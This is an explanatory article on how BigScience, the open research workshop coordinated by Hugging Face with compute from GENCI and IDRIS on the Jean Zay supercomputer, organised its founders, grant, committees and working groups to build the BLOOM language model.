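# Who coordinated BigScience, the open research workshop that built the BLOOM language model

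## BigScience, BLOOM and the institutions behind them

BigScience was an open research workshop that ran from 2021 to 2022 and produced BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 natural and 13 programming languages. Hugging Face, a company known for its open-source language software, coordinated the workshop. Thomas Wolf, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, was general chair. GENCI, the French public body that buys the country's research supercomputers, granted computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer, which was run by IDRIS, a public computing centre near Paris. Volunteer chairs led about thirty working groups, each handling one part of the project, such as gathering text or testing the model.

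Sources differ slightly on who was in charge. According to the BLOOM announcement from CNRS, France's national research organisation (*Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*), Hugging Face launched the project in the spring of 2021. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), a retrospective by seven participants including Wolf, describes an informal collaboration between individual volunteers, hosted by Hugging Face. The scientific paper on the model, *BLOOM* (2024), appeared under the collective name BigScience Workshop and credits BigScience with coordinating the model's development. Wolf's title also varies. He is "General Chair" in BigScience's planning document *Organization* and co-leader of the initiative in the author notes of *NLP needs to be open* (Gallé, Sanh and colleagues). These accounts are compatible, because Hugging Face coordinated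 the workshop, and the workshop, which never became a legal entity, coordinated the work on the model.

### What a large language model is

A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and the model gives each token a probability in the light of the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these. For a text of three tokens:

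p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The vertical bar means "given". Researchers call models that work in this order autoregressive. They can write text as well as score it. Claire Gardent, a CNRS researcher who sat on BigScience's steering committee, explained in CNRS News' *Bigscience* (2022) that they generate text by linking the words most likely to follow one another.

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities, and training sets them. The model predicts the next token of a text whose continuation is already known, and a program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. BLOOM's developers repeated this over 366 billion tokens, though the CNRS announcement put the figure at trillions of words. "Large" is a loose term, but here it usually means close to the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3,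 which OpenAI described in 2020.

Training at that size takes hundreds of graphics processors, or GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Their use is measured in GPU hours, each equal to one GPU used for one hour. BLOOM's final training ran on 384 GPUs. *BLOOM* reports that it took 1,082,990 GPU hours. The CNRS announcement gives five million hours, which is also the amount the founders applied for in early 2021, so it probably describes the grant rather than the final run.

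A model's trained parameters are also called weights. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, examine it and train it further. Developers who keep the weights private can still sell access to the model, but outsiders then see only its inputs and outputs. Even a model with published weights can be expensive to run. VentureBeat (2022) reported an estimate that running GPT-3 on a single rented Amazon machine would cost at least $87,000 a year.

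BigScience licensed its source code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and its model under a Responsible AI License (RAIL). The RAIL allows people to use the model without charge but forbids a list of uses.

### Hugging Face, GENCI, CNRS and IDRIS in 2020

Hugging Face was still a small company in 2020. Its original plan, in 2016, was to build an AI chatbot for teenagers, Julien Chaumond, one of its French founders, told Sifted. The American firm was based in New York and recruited in Paris, where talent was plentiful and cheaper. It changed course when its open-source library, Transformers, became more popular than chatbots were likely to be. The library gave programmers a common way to use language models built by others, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. At the end of 2019, according to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face raises $15 million to build open source community*,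 more than 1,000 companies used its products, and the investors in its new funding round included Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. That round brought the company's total funding to $20.2 million, according to AlleyWatch.

Hugging Face had a large following among people who work with language models, but little money compared with the organizations that train large ones. The Jean Zay supercomputer had cost 25 million euros, more than the company had ever raised. Hugging Face could not have trained a model on the scale of GPT-3 without using someone else's computer.

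GENCI (*Grand équipement national de calcul intensif*) was the body that could grant one. Founded in 2007, it is legally a company, but all its owners are public or academic. According to GENCI's *Who we are*, the French state holds 49 per cent through the ministry of higher education and research, the CNRS and the atomic energy commission CEA hold 20 per cent each, the universities' association France Universités holds 10 per cent, and Inria, the national institute for computer science, holds 1 per cent. GENCI had 19 staff in October 2022, according to its slides from that month (GENCI, 2022). It buys the national supercomputers, places them in three computing centres run by its owners, and allocates time on them. Researchers apply, and committees of experts in eleven subject areas assess the applications. Successful applicants pay nothing but agree to publish their results.

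The CNRS (*Centre national de la recherche scientifique*) is France's national research organisation. It was involved both as the employer of many of the country's language researchers and as the parent of IDRIS, one of those three computing centres. IDRIS opened in 1993 in Orsay, south of Paris. In a brochure from this period, IDRIS (2020) reported a staff of about forty engineers, technicians and administrators. They kept the machines running seven days a week, maintained the network and helped scientists adapt their programs. By then, one branch of the support team dealt only with artificial intelligence. IDRIS served about 250 high-performance computing projects a year.

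GENCI owns the Jean Zay supercomputer and decides, with its committees, who may use it. IDRIS operates the machine and applies those decisions. Neither planned to build its own language model or had ever hosted a project run by a loose international group of volunteers.

### Jean Zay

The supercomputer is named after Jean Zay, the education minister from 1936 to 1939, who founded the CNRS with the physicist Jean Perrin. Hewlett Packard Enterprise designed it, and IDRIS installed it in 2019. When France inaugurated it on 24 January 2020, Université Paris-Saclay's *A powerful supercomputer on the campus of Paris-Saclay* presented it as part of AI for Humanity, President Macron's plan to make the country a leader in AI. The plan also shaped the rules of access, so AI researchers did not have to wait for the twice-yearly calls for projects as scientists in other disciplines did.

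When installed, the machine had 1,292 GPUs and a peak speed of 15.9 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion arithmetical operations per second). An extension in the summer of 2020 added 1,404 GPUs, bringing the total to 2,696, the "close to 2700 GPUs" that Akiki and colleagues recall from the founders' first talks. The extension raised the peak to 28 petaflops, which CNRS reckoned in *Jean Zay, France's most powerful supercomputer for research* would have put the machine tenth in the latest world ranking at the time.

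| | At installation, 2019 | After the extension of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | 15.9 petaflops | 28 petaflops |
| GPUs | 1,292 | 2,696 |

The founders were asking for five million GPU hours for one project, about a fifth of the some 23.6 million hours that the enlarged machine could deliver in a year if every GPU ran without a break. More than 600 projects and 1,600 researchers already shared the computer.

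BLOOM's final training used newer chips, Nvidia A100s. GENCI had announced a further extension of 52 servers for early 2022, each with eight processors of this type. The Jean Zay supercomputer has since become much more powerful, reaching 125.9 petaflops with the extension that France inaugurated in May 2025, according to CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer*.

### Large models in 2020

Researchers had found that language models tend to improve as they get larger, sometimes along a predictable curve and sometimes in jumps, and that a large enough model could do a task it had never specifically trained for, given an instruction or a few examples in its input. Both findings favoured those who could pay to train larger models. BigScience's *Introduction*, the organisers' statement of purpose, describes the result as a "stranglehold" of big technology companies on the field.

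The organisers' main example was GPT-3. Many universities had no access to it, and those that did could not see the training data or the checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save during training. Without these, outsiders cannot answer some basic questions, such as whether a model worked out a correct answer or reproduced it from the training text. The organisers added that companies duplicated each other's energy use by training similar models in private, that the models mostly served English, and that their training text contained stereotypes and personal information.

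This argument is one-sided, and the *BLOOM* paper itself narrows it. Until shortly before BLOOM, developers had mostly withheld autoregressive language models, which learn by continuing a text. But they had long released models from the other main family, including BERT and T5, which learn by filling gaps in a text.

A second criticism concerned the size of the models. Akiki and colleagues date the start of BigScience to January 2021, a few months after Emily Bender and her co-authors had drawn attention to the risks of treating ever larger models as the main route to progress. (The paper by Bender and her co-authors is dated 2021, so the debate must have started before its formal publication.) Part of the worry was that people with little internet access leave little text online, and a model trained on internet text can reproduce that imbalance and make it worse.

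BigScience took up only part of this. Its founders decided early on to build a large model, with about 100 billion parameters. They proposed that legal scholars, linguists and speakers of many languages help define the model before anyone trained it. Akiki and colleagues contrast this with an industry habit of "train first, ask questions later". This approach answers the narrower complaint that a few companies were building such models without involving anyone else, but it would not have satisfied someone who thought that models of this size should not exist.

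BigScience had one precedent in EleutherAI, a non-profit collective of researchers that was already training and releasing models. The *BLOOM* paper describes EleutherAI as the only non-corporate group outside China that was developing large autoregressive models before BigScience began. That claim has several qualifications and comes from people with an interest in showing that such groups were rare, but it concedes that BigScience was not the first open alternative. VentureBeat wrote that EleutherAI's releases had made it easier to experiment with such models, while BigScience had a broader scope and also meant to work on their technical shortcomings and discuss their social effects.

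### The comparison with CERN

The name BigScience refers to a style of research that took shape in the 1940s, in which very large teams, divided into specialised groups, work for years on projects no single laboratory could manage. Akiki and colleagues cite as examples the Moon landing, the sequencing of the human genome, the detection of gravitational waves and the measurement of the Higgs boson's mass. The organisers' favourite model was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, with its Large Hadron Collider. In slides for a June 2021 talk for Hugging Face, Tunstall (2021) credited the collider with bringing together more than 10,000 researchers from over 100 countries, and with the discovery of 59 new hadrons and more than 2,800 papers. He then asked whether it was time for AI to have similar collaborations.

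The argument is an analogy with particle colliders. Physicists share colliders because building one each would be ruinously expensive, and because one good instrument open to all serves everyone better than many closed ones. A large language model is also expensive to make, and many researchers want to study one, so it would make sense to build one together, record how it was done and give everybody access. The case for sharing a model is stronger in one respect, since a published model can be copied and sent anywhere.

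The analogy with CERN is much weaker, though, as a description of how BigScience would be organised. CERN is a permanent institution with member states, a budget and its own staff. BigScience had a one-year plan, computing time on a machine owned by GENCI, and participants who mostly had other jobs. More than 1,200 people eventually registered, but nobody could order them to do anything. The organisers instead adopted the academic workshop, a form researchers already knew, which has a general chair and committees and relies on volunteers for the rest.

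## Late 2020 to spring 2021: the founders, the compute grant and the committees

BigScience began as a conversation between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, and Stéphane Requena, whom HPCwire identifies as GENCI's director of innovation and technology. It became a workshop only after the founders had a goal, more than 200 participants and a computer they hoped to use.

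The talks began with Jean Zay. Akiki and colleagues recall that the three discussed what a cluster of that size could offer artificial intelligence and quickly settled on a very large language model. Part of the machine seems to have stood idle after its extension in summer 2020. In November, Jean Zay users (2020), a guide that AI researchers and engineers wrote for one another, described the machine's GPU section as "very much underused". The writers wanted to attract users, so they had some reason to stress the spare capacity. But if they were right, a request for millions of hours would have been easier to grant that winter than if the machine had been crowded.

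Accounts of who started BigScience differ in emphasis. In the planning document *Organization*, BigScience credits Wolf, Requena and Lavallée together as the early driving force behind an open collaboration modelled on CERN. In its French press release on BLOOM, CNRS (2022) says that Hugging Face initiated the project with support from the CNRS, GENCI and the research ministry. The press release understates the role of the public bodies, since two of the three people in the first talks worked for them.

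The sources also disagree about when the project started. Akiki and colleagues place the talks in late 2020 and early 2021 and the start of the project in January 2021. An article by participants for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also gives January. BigScience's short history of the project dates the start of the talks to early 2021. The trade publication ActuIA does too, but its wording is so close to the short history's that it is hardly an independent source. The CNRS press release and GENCI's English version of it give spring 2021.

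Most of the difference between these dates disappears if the writers meant different events: conversations over the winter, a grant application in February and a public opening in the spring. The opening still has two dates, however. ActuIA puts the kick-off workshop at the end of April, while Akiki and colleagues refer to a launch event in May. They may have meant the online public workshop that ActuIA announced for 21 and 22 May.

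### The founding members

Victor Sanh and Yacine Jernite, of Hugging Face's science team, are the first people BigScience names as joining the original three. Researchers from French universities and companies joined at about the same time and helped turn the idea into a grant application. Sanh and Jernite kept central roles afterwards, Sanh on the model and Jernite on the data.

BigScience uses the term "founding members" for those who took part in writing that application. Besides Hugging Face, GENCI and IDRIS, BigScience's *Founding members* describes the following research groups:

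| Group | Home institution | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| MILES | ESPCI and LAMSADE (Université Dauphine, PSL, CNRS) | Neural language models and their robustness |
| MELODI | IRIT, University of Toulouse | Meaning and context in language, detection of bias |
| LinkMedia | IRISA, listed with IMATAG and the CNRS | Detection of fake news in text and images |
| ATILF | Université de Lorraine and CNRS | Building and annotating language resources |
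| Laboratoire de Linguistique Formelle | University of Paris | All aspects of language, French language models |
| GdR TAL | CNRS | National network of researchers in language processing |
| UMR 1093 | INSERM and CNRS, Dijon | Language processing in the human brain |

These groups wanted different things from a large model. The Dijon researchers study how well a language model's internal representations predict a human brain's responses to the same words, and they hoped a better model would explain those responses better. LinkMedia needed artificial text to learn how to detect it. The Toulouse group mostly adapted existing models to particular tasks.

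The Paris laboratory had the most relevant experience. It had helped release FlauBERT, a French model, and had adapted GPT-2 to French in a version with more than a billion parameters. That is the largest model mentioned in any of the groups' descriptions, and it was roughly a hundredth of the size the founders had in mind. The founding laboratories knew a great deal about language and about using models but, judging by these descriptions, had not trained a model close to that size.

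GENCI and IDRIS are on the same list, which, taken literally, means that the computer's owner and operator helped write the request to use it. The usual review by GENCI's expert committees limits this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Their presence on the list also makes the application look more like a joint plan by the applicants and the computing centre than a request from outsiders.

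Which companies were founders is harder to establish. BigScience's short history lists start-ups, smaller firms and larger industrial groups among the founding members. ActuIA named Airbus, Ubisoft, Facebook, Systran and the cloud provider OVH as contributors in the spring of 2021, but the project had opened to outsiders by then, so a company contributing in May had not necessarily helped with the application in February.

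### The application for five million hours

The founders applied in February 2021 for five million GPU hours on Jean Zay. Hugging Face filed the application in its own name, which it could do as a private company. GENCI (2025), in slides on its current rules, describes access as open to academic and industrial researchers, with scientific excellence as the criterion.

According to Akiki and colleagues, the founders emphasised openness, inclusion and responsibility in their application. The founders argued that the grant would let a wider range of people, especially those outside the richest American industrial laboratories, help to define, build and question a language model about the size of GPT-3. Having promised outsiders a share in the early decisions, they had to find these people and give them a way to take part. Akiki and colleagues present the list of research topics and the committee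 structure as ways of keeping that promise.

Five million hours was an unusually large request. It was a hundred times the limit of 50,000 GPU hours that GENCI's *New allocation campaign* (2022) set a year later, in revised procedures, for light, year-round access; anything larger had to go through the regular calls. ActuIA reported that the grant came to a quarter of the machine's capacity, though it was a fifth of the theoretical maximum. The two figures agree if the machine could deliver about 20 million hours in practice, or 85 per cent of that maximum, which is plausible given the need for maintenance. This explanation is a guess, because ActuIA does not say how it reached its figure.

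GENCI approved the request within about three months. ActuIA, writing between the April kick-off and the May workshop, already described the five million hours as available. Akiki and colleagues give the grant's allocation number, 2021-A0101012475, in their acknowledgements. The grant is harder to price, because the time was free and no bill exists, and the CNRS press release gives the amount of computing only in hours.

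### Who could use the machine

The grant's conditions were a poor fit for an open international project. BigScience's *On the collaborative task and the compute facilities usage* explains to participants that IDRIS gave access only to named individuals, not to organisations. Each person had to connect from a fixed IP address in France and pass a French government background check, which could take a few months and allowed no appeal. The organisers told participants that they did not expect Jean Zay to become accessible to everyone.

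Because Hugging Face had filed the compute grant application, any extension of the project needed prior approval from the supercomputer's administrative staff, and every experiment on the machine had to stay within the application's scope. Somebody in Nairobi or São Paulo could join the workshop, argue about the model's design and write code for it, but a person with an account in France had to run that code on Jean Zay. The few people with accounts had practical influence that appears in no description of the committees, because anyone who wanted to run a large experiment on the machine needed their help.

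The organisers tried to contain this by proposing that participants discuss experiments before running them. A participant would first post the scientific question, the hypothesis, the possible outcome and the next step in case of success or failure on the forum. Participants with a suitable server would then run the experiment themselves. Larger experiments would run on rented machines, possibly from OVH, or on Jean Zay, where the organisers wanted to save most of the computing hours for the final, full-sized model. A shared spreadsheet would record who was running what, and where.

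VentureBeat reported in January 2022 that BigScience researchers had trained and evaluated T0, an early model much smaller than BLOOM, using credits from Google's TPU Research Cloud programme and several hours on Jean Zay.

### From grant project to workshop

The founders began inviting researchers from other countries as soon as they had submitted the application. BigScience's timeline dates both steps to February 2021. According to the short history, they had wanted this from the outset, because a group of French laboratories could not credibly offer an inclusive way of doing research. The project soon had more than 200 participants and needed some structure, so the organisers chose to run it as a research workshop, which the short history calls one of the most inclusive, flexible and community-focused structures for collaboration.

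In computer science, a workshop is usually a small meeting, often attached to a larger conference. BigScience kept the light obligations and familiar titles of a workshop, but it lasted a year, under the name "Summer of Language Models 21", and added "collaborative tasks". These tasks, the main part of the project, were to build a large multilingual dataset and then a large multilingual model. Because BigScience was a workshop, the organisers didn't have to found a legal entity, and the project had an end date. The organisers wrote in their *Introduction* that they might repeat the workshop with different tasks if it succeeded.

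According to ActuIA, the plan in spring 2021 was for a model in eight languages, including French, English and several African languages. BLOOM eventually covered 46. The organisers had not yet decided whether to release the dataset and the model to everyone or only to researchers who identified themselves.

Although the workshop was open, BigScience's *How to join* restricts its organisation to researchers, meaning people at a research organisation in a university or a company, and people with professional expertise relevant to the project's social aspects. It also says that BigScience was not a good place to learn about AI or find a mentor, and did not aim to supply models ready for commercial use. Enthusiasts and the general public could sign up for news of separate events. According to BigScience's *Participants* (2022), everyone who joined filled in a form and signed a code of conduct.

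The collaboration had about 260 people when the organisers wrote *Organization*. ActuIA counted more than 250 researchers from about a hundred institutions. *Organization* sets out a general chair, two steering committees, an Organization Committee and a Program Committee.

### The general chair and the Scientific Steering Committee

*Organization* mentions Wolf's post as general chair in one sentence, mostly about the project's origin, and attaches no powers to it. The document gives no term of office and no procedure for choosing or replacing the chair. These omissions would be normal for an academic workshop, where the general chair is commonly the person who proposed the event and answers for it. They matter more in a project with five million GPU hours to use, because readers cannot tell from the document whether Wolf could overrule anyone.

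In its guide to the working groups, BigScience names Wolf in particular as someone who might turn down a prospective chair or ask a chair to step down. He was also one of sixteen members of the group that organised the workshop. He had co-founded the company that filed the grant application, and most of the discussion took place on that company's messaging system. These facts probably gave him more influence than his title did.

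The Scientific Steering Committee was closer to a general assembly than a board. Its members were all of the roughly 260 people in the collaboration that had given rise to the workshop. They could propose research directions, suggest new members and working groups, and comment on any scientific or organisational question, but their advice was not binding. The organisers promised to keep them regularly informed. They defended the committee's size as a guarantee of diversity, given the wide range of questions the project raised.

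According to the guide to the working groups, everyone who joined was an adviser by default, and advisers were expected only to read a newsletter every two weeks and offer feedback. It is unclear whether the many people who registered later also became members of the committee, because *Organization* defines the committee by reference to the original collaboration. It would have made little difference, since advisers and committee members had the same right to comment and no vote.

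The phrase "steering committee" can therefore be ambiguous in other sources. CNRS News, for example, did not specify which of the two committees Claire Gardent, a CNRS researcher, belonged to. She may have been one of the few people overseeing the public computer or one of several hundred advisers.

### The Public Infrastructure Steering Committee

The Public Infrastructure Steering Committee was the only committee with a formal right to stop something. Its members were stakeholders in Jean Zay, the main public computer that the project used. They monitored whether BigScience kept to the machine's intended purpose and rules, and whether the project benefited, on balance, the communities that the machine served. The second concern was reasonable because hundreds of other research projects shared the same processors.

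For this the committee had an advisory role and could veto the Organization Committee's decisions on how the project might use the infrastructure and what data might pass through it. To use the veto, the committee needed a two-thirds majority of its own members. *Organization* does not name the members or set the number of seats, but it provides for a change of membership if another supercomputer began to supply a significant share of the computing.

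Suppose the committee had nine members, and the working groups responsible for data decided to copy a large collection of forum posts onto Jean Zay for training. Some committee members object that the posts contain names and medical details. Under the rule, blocking the transfer would take two thirds of the votes, or six. If only five members voted to block it, the transfer would go ahead even though a majority opposed it. The rule therefore favoured the organisers in close cases, because four of the nine members could keep a plan from being blocked.

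If the objectors found a sixth vote, the working groups could still keep the forum posts on another server, study them and publish a paper about them, because the veto applied only to the public machine, Jean Zay. They could not train the model on the posts there, however, since the training program has to read the text on the computer where it runs. As long as the project had no other machine of comparable size, the committee could therefore keep data out of the final model by vetoing its use on Jean Zay. It could not use this veto to add a language or choose the terms of the licence.

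*Organization* does not specify whether the two thirds refers to all members or only to those who vote. In the example, if only six of the nine members voted, four votes would be enough if the two thirds refers to those who vote, but six would be needed if it refers to all members.

There is no known record of a veto, and Akiki and colleagues do not describe one in their retrospective. The committee may have had no objections, or its members may have raised them early enough for the organisers to change course. The public bodies may also have had no need of the veto, since IDRIS already controlled the accounts, the administrative staff had to approve any extension of the project, and the original application limited what participants could run. The organisers also promised to consult the committee, case by case, when they wanted to give more people access. The veto gave those responsible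 for the machine a say within the workshop, in addition to the control that GENCI and IDRIS had over it from outside.

### The Organization Committee and the Program Committee

The Organization Committee did the work and made most of the decisions. It consisted of the working groups, with no separate board. Each group had at least one chair to keep the work moving and moderate discussion. Participants could ask to join any group if they could commit some time and had an interest or some expertise in its subject. A person could therefore move from the 260-member advisory committee to the Organization Committee by adding their name to a shared document and taking part.

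This arrangement gave the groups a good deal of authority over the results. Under the guide to the working groups, the organisers in charge of the dataset would decide whether everyone or only authenticated researchers could download it, a question that involved European privacy law. Those in charge of the model would make the same choice about the model. The guide did not reserve either decision for Hugging Face or GENCI.

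The "Workshop organization" working group, whose name is easily confused with the committee's, was led by Angela Fan, Matthias Gallé and Suzana Ilić. It decided how to structure the collaboration, planned the live events, sent out newsletters and negotiated with computing suppliers, which made it the closest thing BigScience had to an executive. Its members included Wolf, Sanh and Jernite, as well as people from outside Hugging Face. The group voted when the working groups could not agree on who should be a chair.

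*Organization* lists the Program Committee as still "to be created" and assigns it no duties. At an ordinary workshop, such a committee reviews submitted papers and chooses the talks. BigScience had no papers to select at this stage, and the organisers appear to have listed the committee because workshops usually have one. ActuIA's description of the project that spring mentions only a steering committee and an organising committee.

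### Communication and the consensus rule

Participants talked mostly on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They joined Hugging Face's company account as guests and could see the channels of their working groups. They kept working documents in a shared Google Drive folder and also had a discussion forum. According to BigScience's *General introduction to the tools*, anyone on the internet could read the folder and the forum, but only participants could write in them. Akiki and colleagues add that comments in the margins of the documents became an important place for discussion, and that programmers settled many technical questions on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code.

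This made BigScience far more transparent than a company laboratory. Outsiders could follow the drafts and see what a group had decided, but they could not read the Slack discussions where members had often argued over the decision. The surviving public documents are therefore better evidence of the workshop's rules and results than of who persuaded whom.

To keep the groups in touch, the chairs held a joint call every two weeks, and a newsletter went out to all participants. Six live events brought the whole project together, from the kick-off to a closing workshop on 27 May 2022, which people could attend in person or online. The organisers otherwise preferred writing to meetings, so that people in distant time zones or with little time could take part when it suited them. Akiki and colleagues admit that this only partly worked. Anything subtle had to be conveyed in live meetings, which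 were hard to schedule with participants on almost every continent.

The groups made decisions by consensus, meaning that before going ahead, a group had to address every concern raised by participants who were directly affected or had relevant expertise. A group choosing how to split text into tokens, for example, would have had to answer a Vietnamese speaker who thought the method suited Vietnamese badly. It would not have needed approval from all 260 participants, or even a majority. The chairs were responsible for making sure people in other groups knew when a decision that concerned them was under discussion.

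Such a rule is weak because a group can "address" a concern either by changing its plan or by explaining why it will not. Akiki and colleagues do not describe any procedure for a participant who found the explanation inadequate. In practice, it must have been mostly the chairs who decided when a discussion was over. The rule also assumed that people had time to object. A legal scholar who read the documents once a month had the same right to be heard as an engineer who was on Slack all day, but was much less likely to hear about a decision before the group made it.

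The dates on which the Jean Zay supercomputer would be available fixed the deadline for the training data, which left the groups even less time. Ideally, the organisers would have settled the rules for holding data first, then looked for sources, prepared and analysed the text, and used the analysis to improve the rules. Instead, the groups had to do much of this in parallel, and Akiki and colleagues concede that this worked better in some parts of the project than in others. Reaching consensus could take indefinitely long, but the grant had an end date. When the two conflicted, Hugging Face often provided the extra staff and resources to meet the deadline.

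## 2021: the working groups and their chairs

BigScience introduced its first working groups at an online kick-off on 28 April 2021. According to BigScience's *Kick off event April 28th 2021* (2021), the organisers ran the same two-hour session twice to suit different time zones, and invited people to join a group or propose a new one. Akiki and colleagues recall ten initial proposals, which matched the expertise and interests of those already involved. By the end there were thirty groups.

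### From ten groups to thirty

To propose a group, a participant copied a template into a shared Google document and described what the group would do. The proposer didn't have to do anything else, not even offer to lead the group. The same document listed BigScience's working groups. One on mathematics, which wanted to collect theorem-proving data and train a public model on it, had two chairs and ten other members. Nobody had signed up to chair or join a proposed group on code-mixed text, in which people switch between languages such as Hindi and English, although it was an obvious topic for a multilingual project.

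Other groups formed when larger ones split. After a discussion at the kick-off, the modelling team divided into six task forces, then merged the two that covered the model's architecture and its size. The data team planned three groups, for governance, sourcing and tooling, but the governance group soon had subgroups on law and privacy with their own chairs.

The figure of thirty depends on what one counts. BigScience's list describes 26 groups, not counting the umbrella entries for data, modelling and evaluation. The organisation chart in *BLOOM* has thirty. It omits privacy and mathematics but adds data analysis, data preparation, a hackathon, media, a "Bloom Book" and the model card, the public description that accompanies a model. Several of the added groups had work to do only once there was data to analyse or a model to describe, so they probably formed after participants had stopped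 updating the list.

### How the groups divided the work

Most groups worked on one part of building the model. The data groups decided which languages and sources to include, who could hold the text and how to prepare it. The modelling groups compared possible designs, and the tokenization group decided how to split multilingual text into tokens. The engineering group handled training on several hundred GPUs. BigScience lists Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS as a member of that group.

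The evaluation groups had to decide what makes a language model good. One chose practical tests, such as translating or summarising a text. Another examined what a model had learned about grammar and the world, and a third tested whether it could do a new kind of task after seeing a few examples. Two other groups covered bias and performance in different languages. All the groups together compiled a spreadsheet of existing tests, which they planned to cut to a short list. They preferred a few datasets with easily interpreted results over many overlapping ones.

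Evaluation was also one of the largest areas by listed membership, with 161 members and eight chairs on 30 July 2021, according to NoOverfitting Lab's *Our researchers are excited to be involved in the collaborative BigScience project* (2021). But people only had to add their names to a list to become members, and the organisers encouraged them to join several groups. *BLOOM* credits only about 70 people with work on evaluation and interpretability.

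A few groups worked across the whole project. The carbon footprint group planned an add-on for Hugging Face's Transformers library that would record energy use and emissions, and wanted to help produce compressed models that would take less energy to run. The social-impact group called itself a "meta-group" because every other group remained responsible for the social effects of its own decisions. Its members were supposed to share their skills with the other groups and look for problems they had in common. The collaborations group looked for ways to involve students and wanted to avoid holding events in countries whose visa rules would keep participants out.

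The biomedical and historical-text groups applied language models to special domains. The biomedical group's work ranged from finding medical text to protecting patients' privacy. The historical-text group had to deal with text-recognition errors in scans of old documents and with words whose meanings have changed.

Akiki and colleagues concede that a much smaller project could have trained a multilingual model. Such a project would have needed the engineering group, some of the modelling groups and enough people to filter an existing text collection. Many of the other groups helped fulfil the founders' promise to give a wider range of people a say in the model.

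### The chairs

The table below combines the contents page and the individual entries of BigScience's list. Data and modelling also had area chairs, who oversaw several related groups.

The list gives no affiliations. Most of those in brackets come from the acknowledgements in *BLOOM*. Those of Giada Pistilli and Margot Mieskes come from the title page of the retrospective by Akiki and colleagues, which dates from December 2022, so either may have changed jobs since 2021. Angela Fan's comes from the entry for *BLOOM* in the French research archive HAL, which is also later than 2021. Suzana Ilić's comes from a speaker's biography on the events site Meetup, written after the model's training had begun. Names without brackets have no affiliation in these sources.

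| Area | Group | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Workshop organisation | Angela Fan (Synalp research team), Matthias Gallé (Naver Labs Europe), Suzana Ilić (Hugging Face and the non-profit MLT) |
| | Collaborations with education and research | Dieuwke Hupkes, François Yvon (Université Paris-Saclay), "Yozh" |
| Data | Area chair | Yacine Jernite (Hugging Face) |
| | Governance | Yacine Jernite, Huu Nguyen, Meg Mitchell |
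| | Legal and ethical scholarship | Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Giada Pistilli (Hugging Face), Somaieh Nikpoor, David Lansky |
| | Privacy | Anima Shukla, Suhas Pai, Huu Nguyen, Hessie Jones, Jenny Chim |
| | Sourcing | Angie McMillan-Major, Pedro Ortiz Suárez (Inria), Zeerak Waseem |
| | Tooling | Albert Villanova, Sampo Pyysalo, Filip Ginter, Colin Raffel |
| Modelling | Area chairs | Victor Sanh (Hugging Face), Stephen Bach |
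| | Architecture and scaling | Julien Launay (LightOn), Iz Beltagy |
| | Metadata | Timo Schick, Nora Kassner |
| | Multilinguality | Vassilina Nikoulina, Hady Elsahar |
| | Prompt engineering | Victor Sanh, Stephen Bach |
| | Retrieval | Nils Reimers |
| | Tokenization | Benoît Sagot (Inria), Samson Tan |
| Evaluation | Extrinsic (practical tasks) | Thomas Scialom (ReciTAL), Verena Rieser, Ehud Reiter |
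| | Intrinsic (linguistic and world knowledge) | Sebastian Gehrmann |
| | Few-shot generalisation | Ellie Pavlick |
| | Bias, fairness and social impact | Aurélie Névéol (Université Paris-Saclay) |
| | Multilinguality | Marine Carpuat, Dan Garrette |
| | Interpretability and visualisation | Hendrik Strobelt, Ryan Teehan |
| Engineering | Engineering and scaling | "Yozh", Max Ryabinin, Minjia Zhang |
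| Social impact | Carbon footprint | Anne-Laure Ligozat (Université Paris-Saclay), Canwen Xu, Sasha Luccioni, Sylvain Viguier |
| | Social impact across groups | Karën Fort (Sorbonne Université), Michael McKenna, Margot Mieskes (Hochschule Darmstadt) |
| | Sharing of the model and dataset | Thomas Wolf (Hugging Face), Valentin Danchev, Danish Contractor, Aaron Gokaslan |
| Special domains | Biomedical | Jason Fries, Debajyoti Datta, Natasha Seelam |
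| | Historical texts | Francesco De Toni, Daniel van Strien |
| | Mathematics | Jelle Piepenbrock, Bartosz Piotrowski |

This makes 65 people, only 16 of whom have an affiliation in the table. Most of the 16 worked in France or for Hugging Face, but this is weak evidence about the other 49, because the acknowledgements mainly thank French laboratories and companies. Some chairs also changed jobs, including Gallé, who had moved to the company Cohere by December 2022.

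The list's contents page has a warning that the chairs were "evolving", and the entries date from different months. The organisation group's entry refers to the April kick-off as a future event, while the mathematics entry cites a paper from September.

This probably explains why the document contradicts itself. Its contents page lists Sanh and Bach as chairs of the prompt engineering group, which studied how to word instructions to a model, but the group's own entry lists it as having no chair yet. The contents page is probably more recent. Sanh and Bach presented the subject with two colleagues at a workshop event that autumn, according to BigScience's *Episode 2 Sept 20th 2021* (2021), though the INLG 2021 conference programme (2021) lists only Sanh and Bach for the same talk.

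The contents page leaves out the historical-text group. Only the groups' own entries list Raffel as a chair of tooling, Reiter as a chair of extrinsic evaluation and Yozh as a chair of collaborations. Nguyen is listed as a chair of data governance only on the contents page. With Reiter included, the evaluation groups have eight chairs, the number NoOverfitting Lab reported in July.

### What chairs had to do

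Chairs coordinated their group's work, organised its decisions and made members feel welcome to suggest things. They also wrote regular summaries, attended the joint calls, kept the introductory material for newcomers up to date and made sure members followed the code of conduct. They represented the project in public too, answering questions at the September event. BigScience's *Episode 3 Dec 2021* (2021) announced that they would introduce and lead round tables at a social event during NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

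The chairs' most demanding duty was to do a bare-bones version of their group's task themselves if the group had no active members. Tunstall included this requirement in his slides for potential volunteers in June 2021. BigScience gave the example of the dataset, for which the chairs would collect text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

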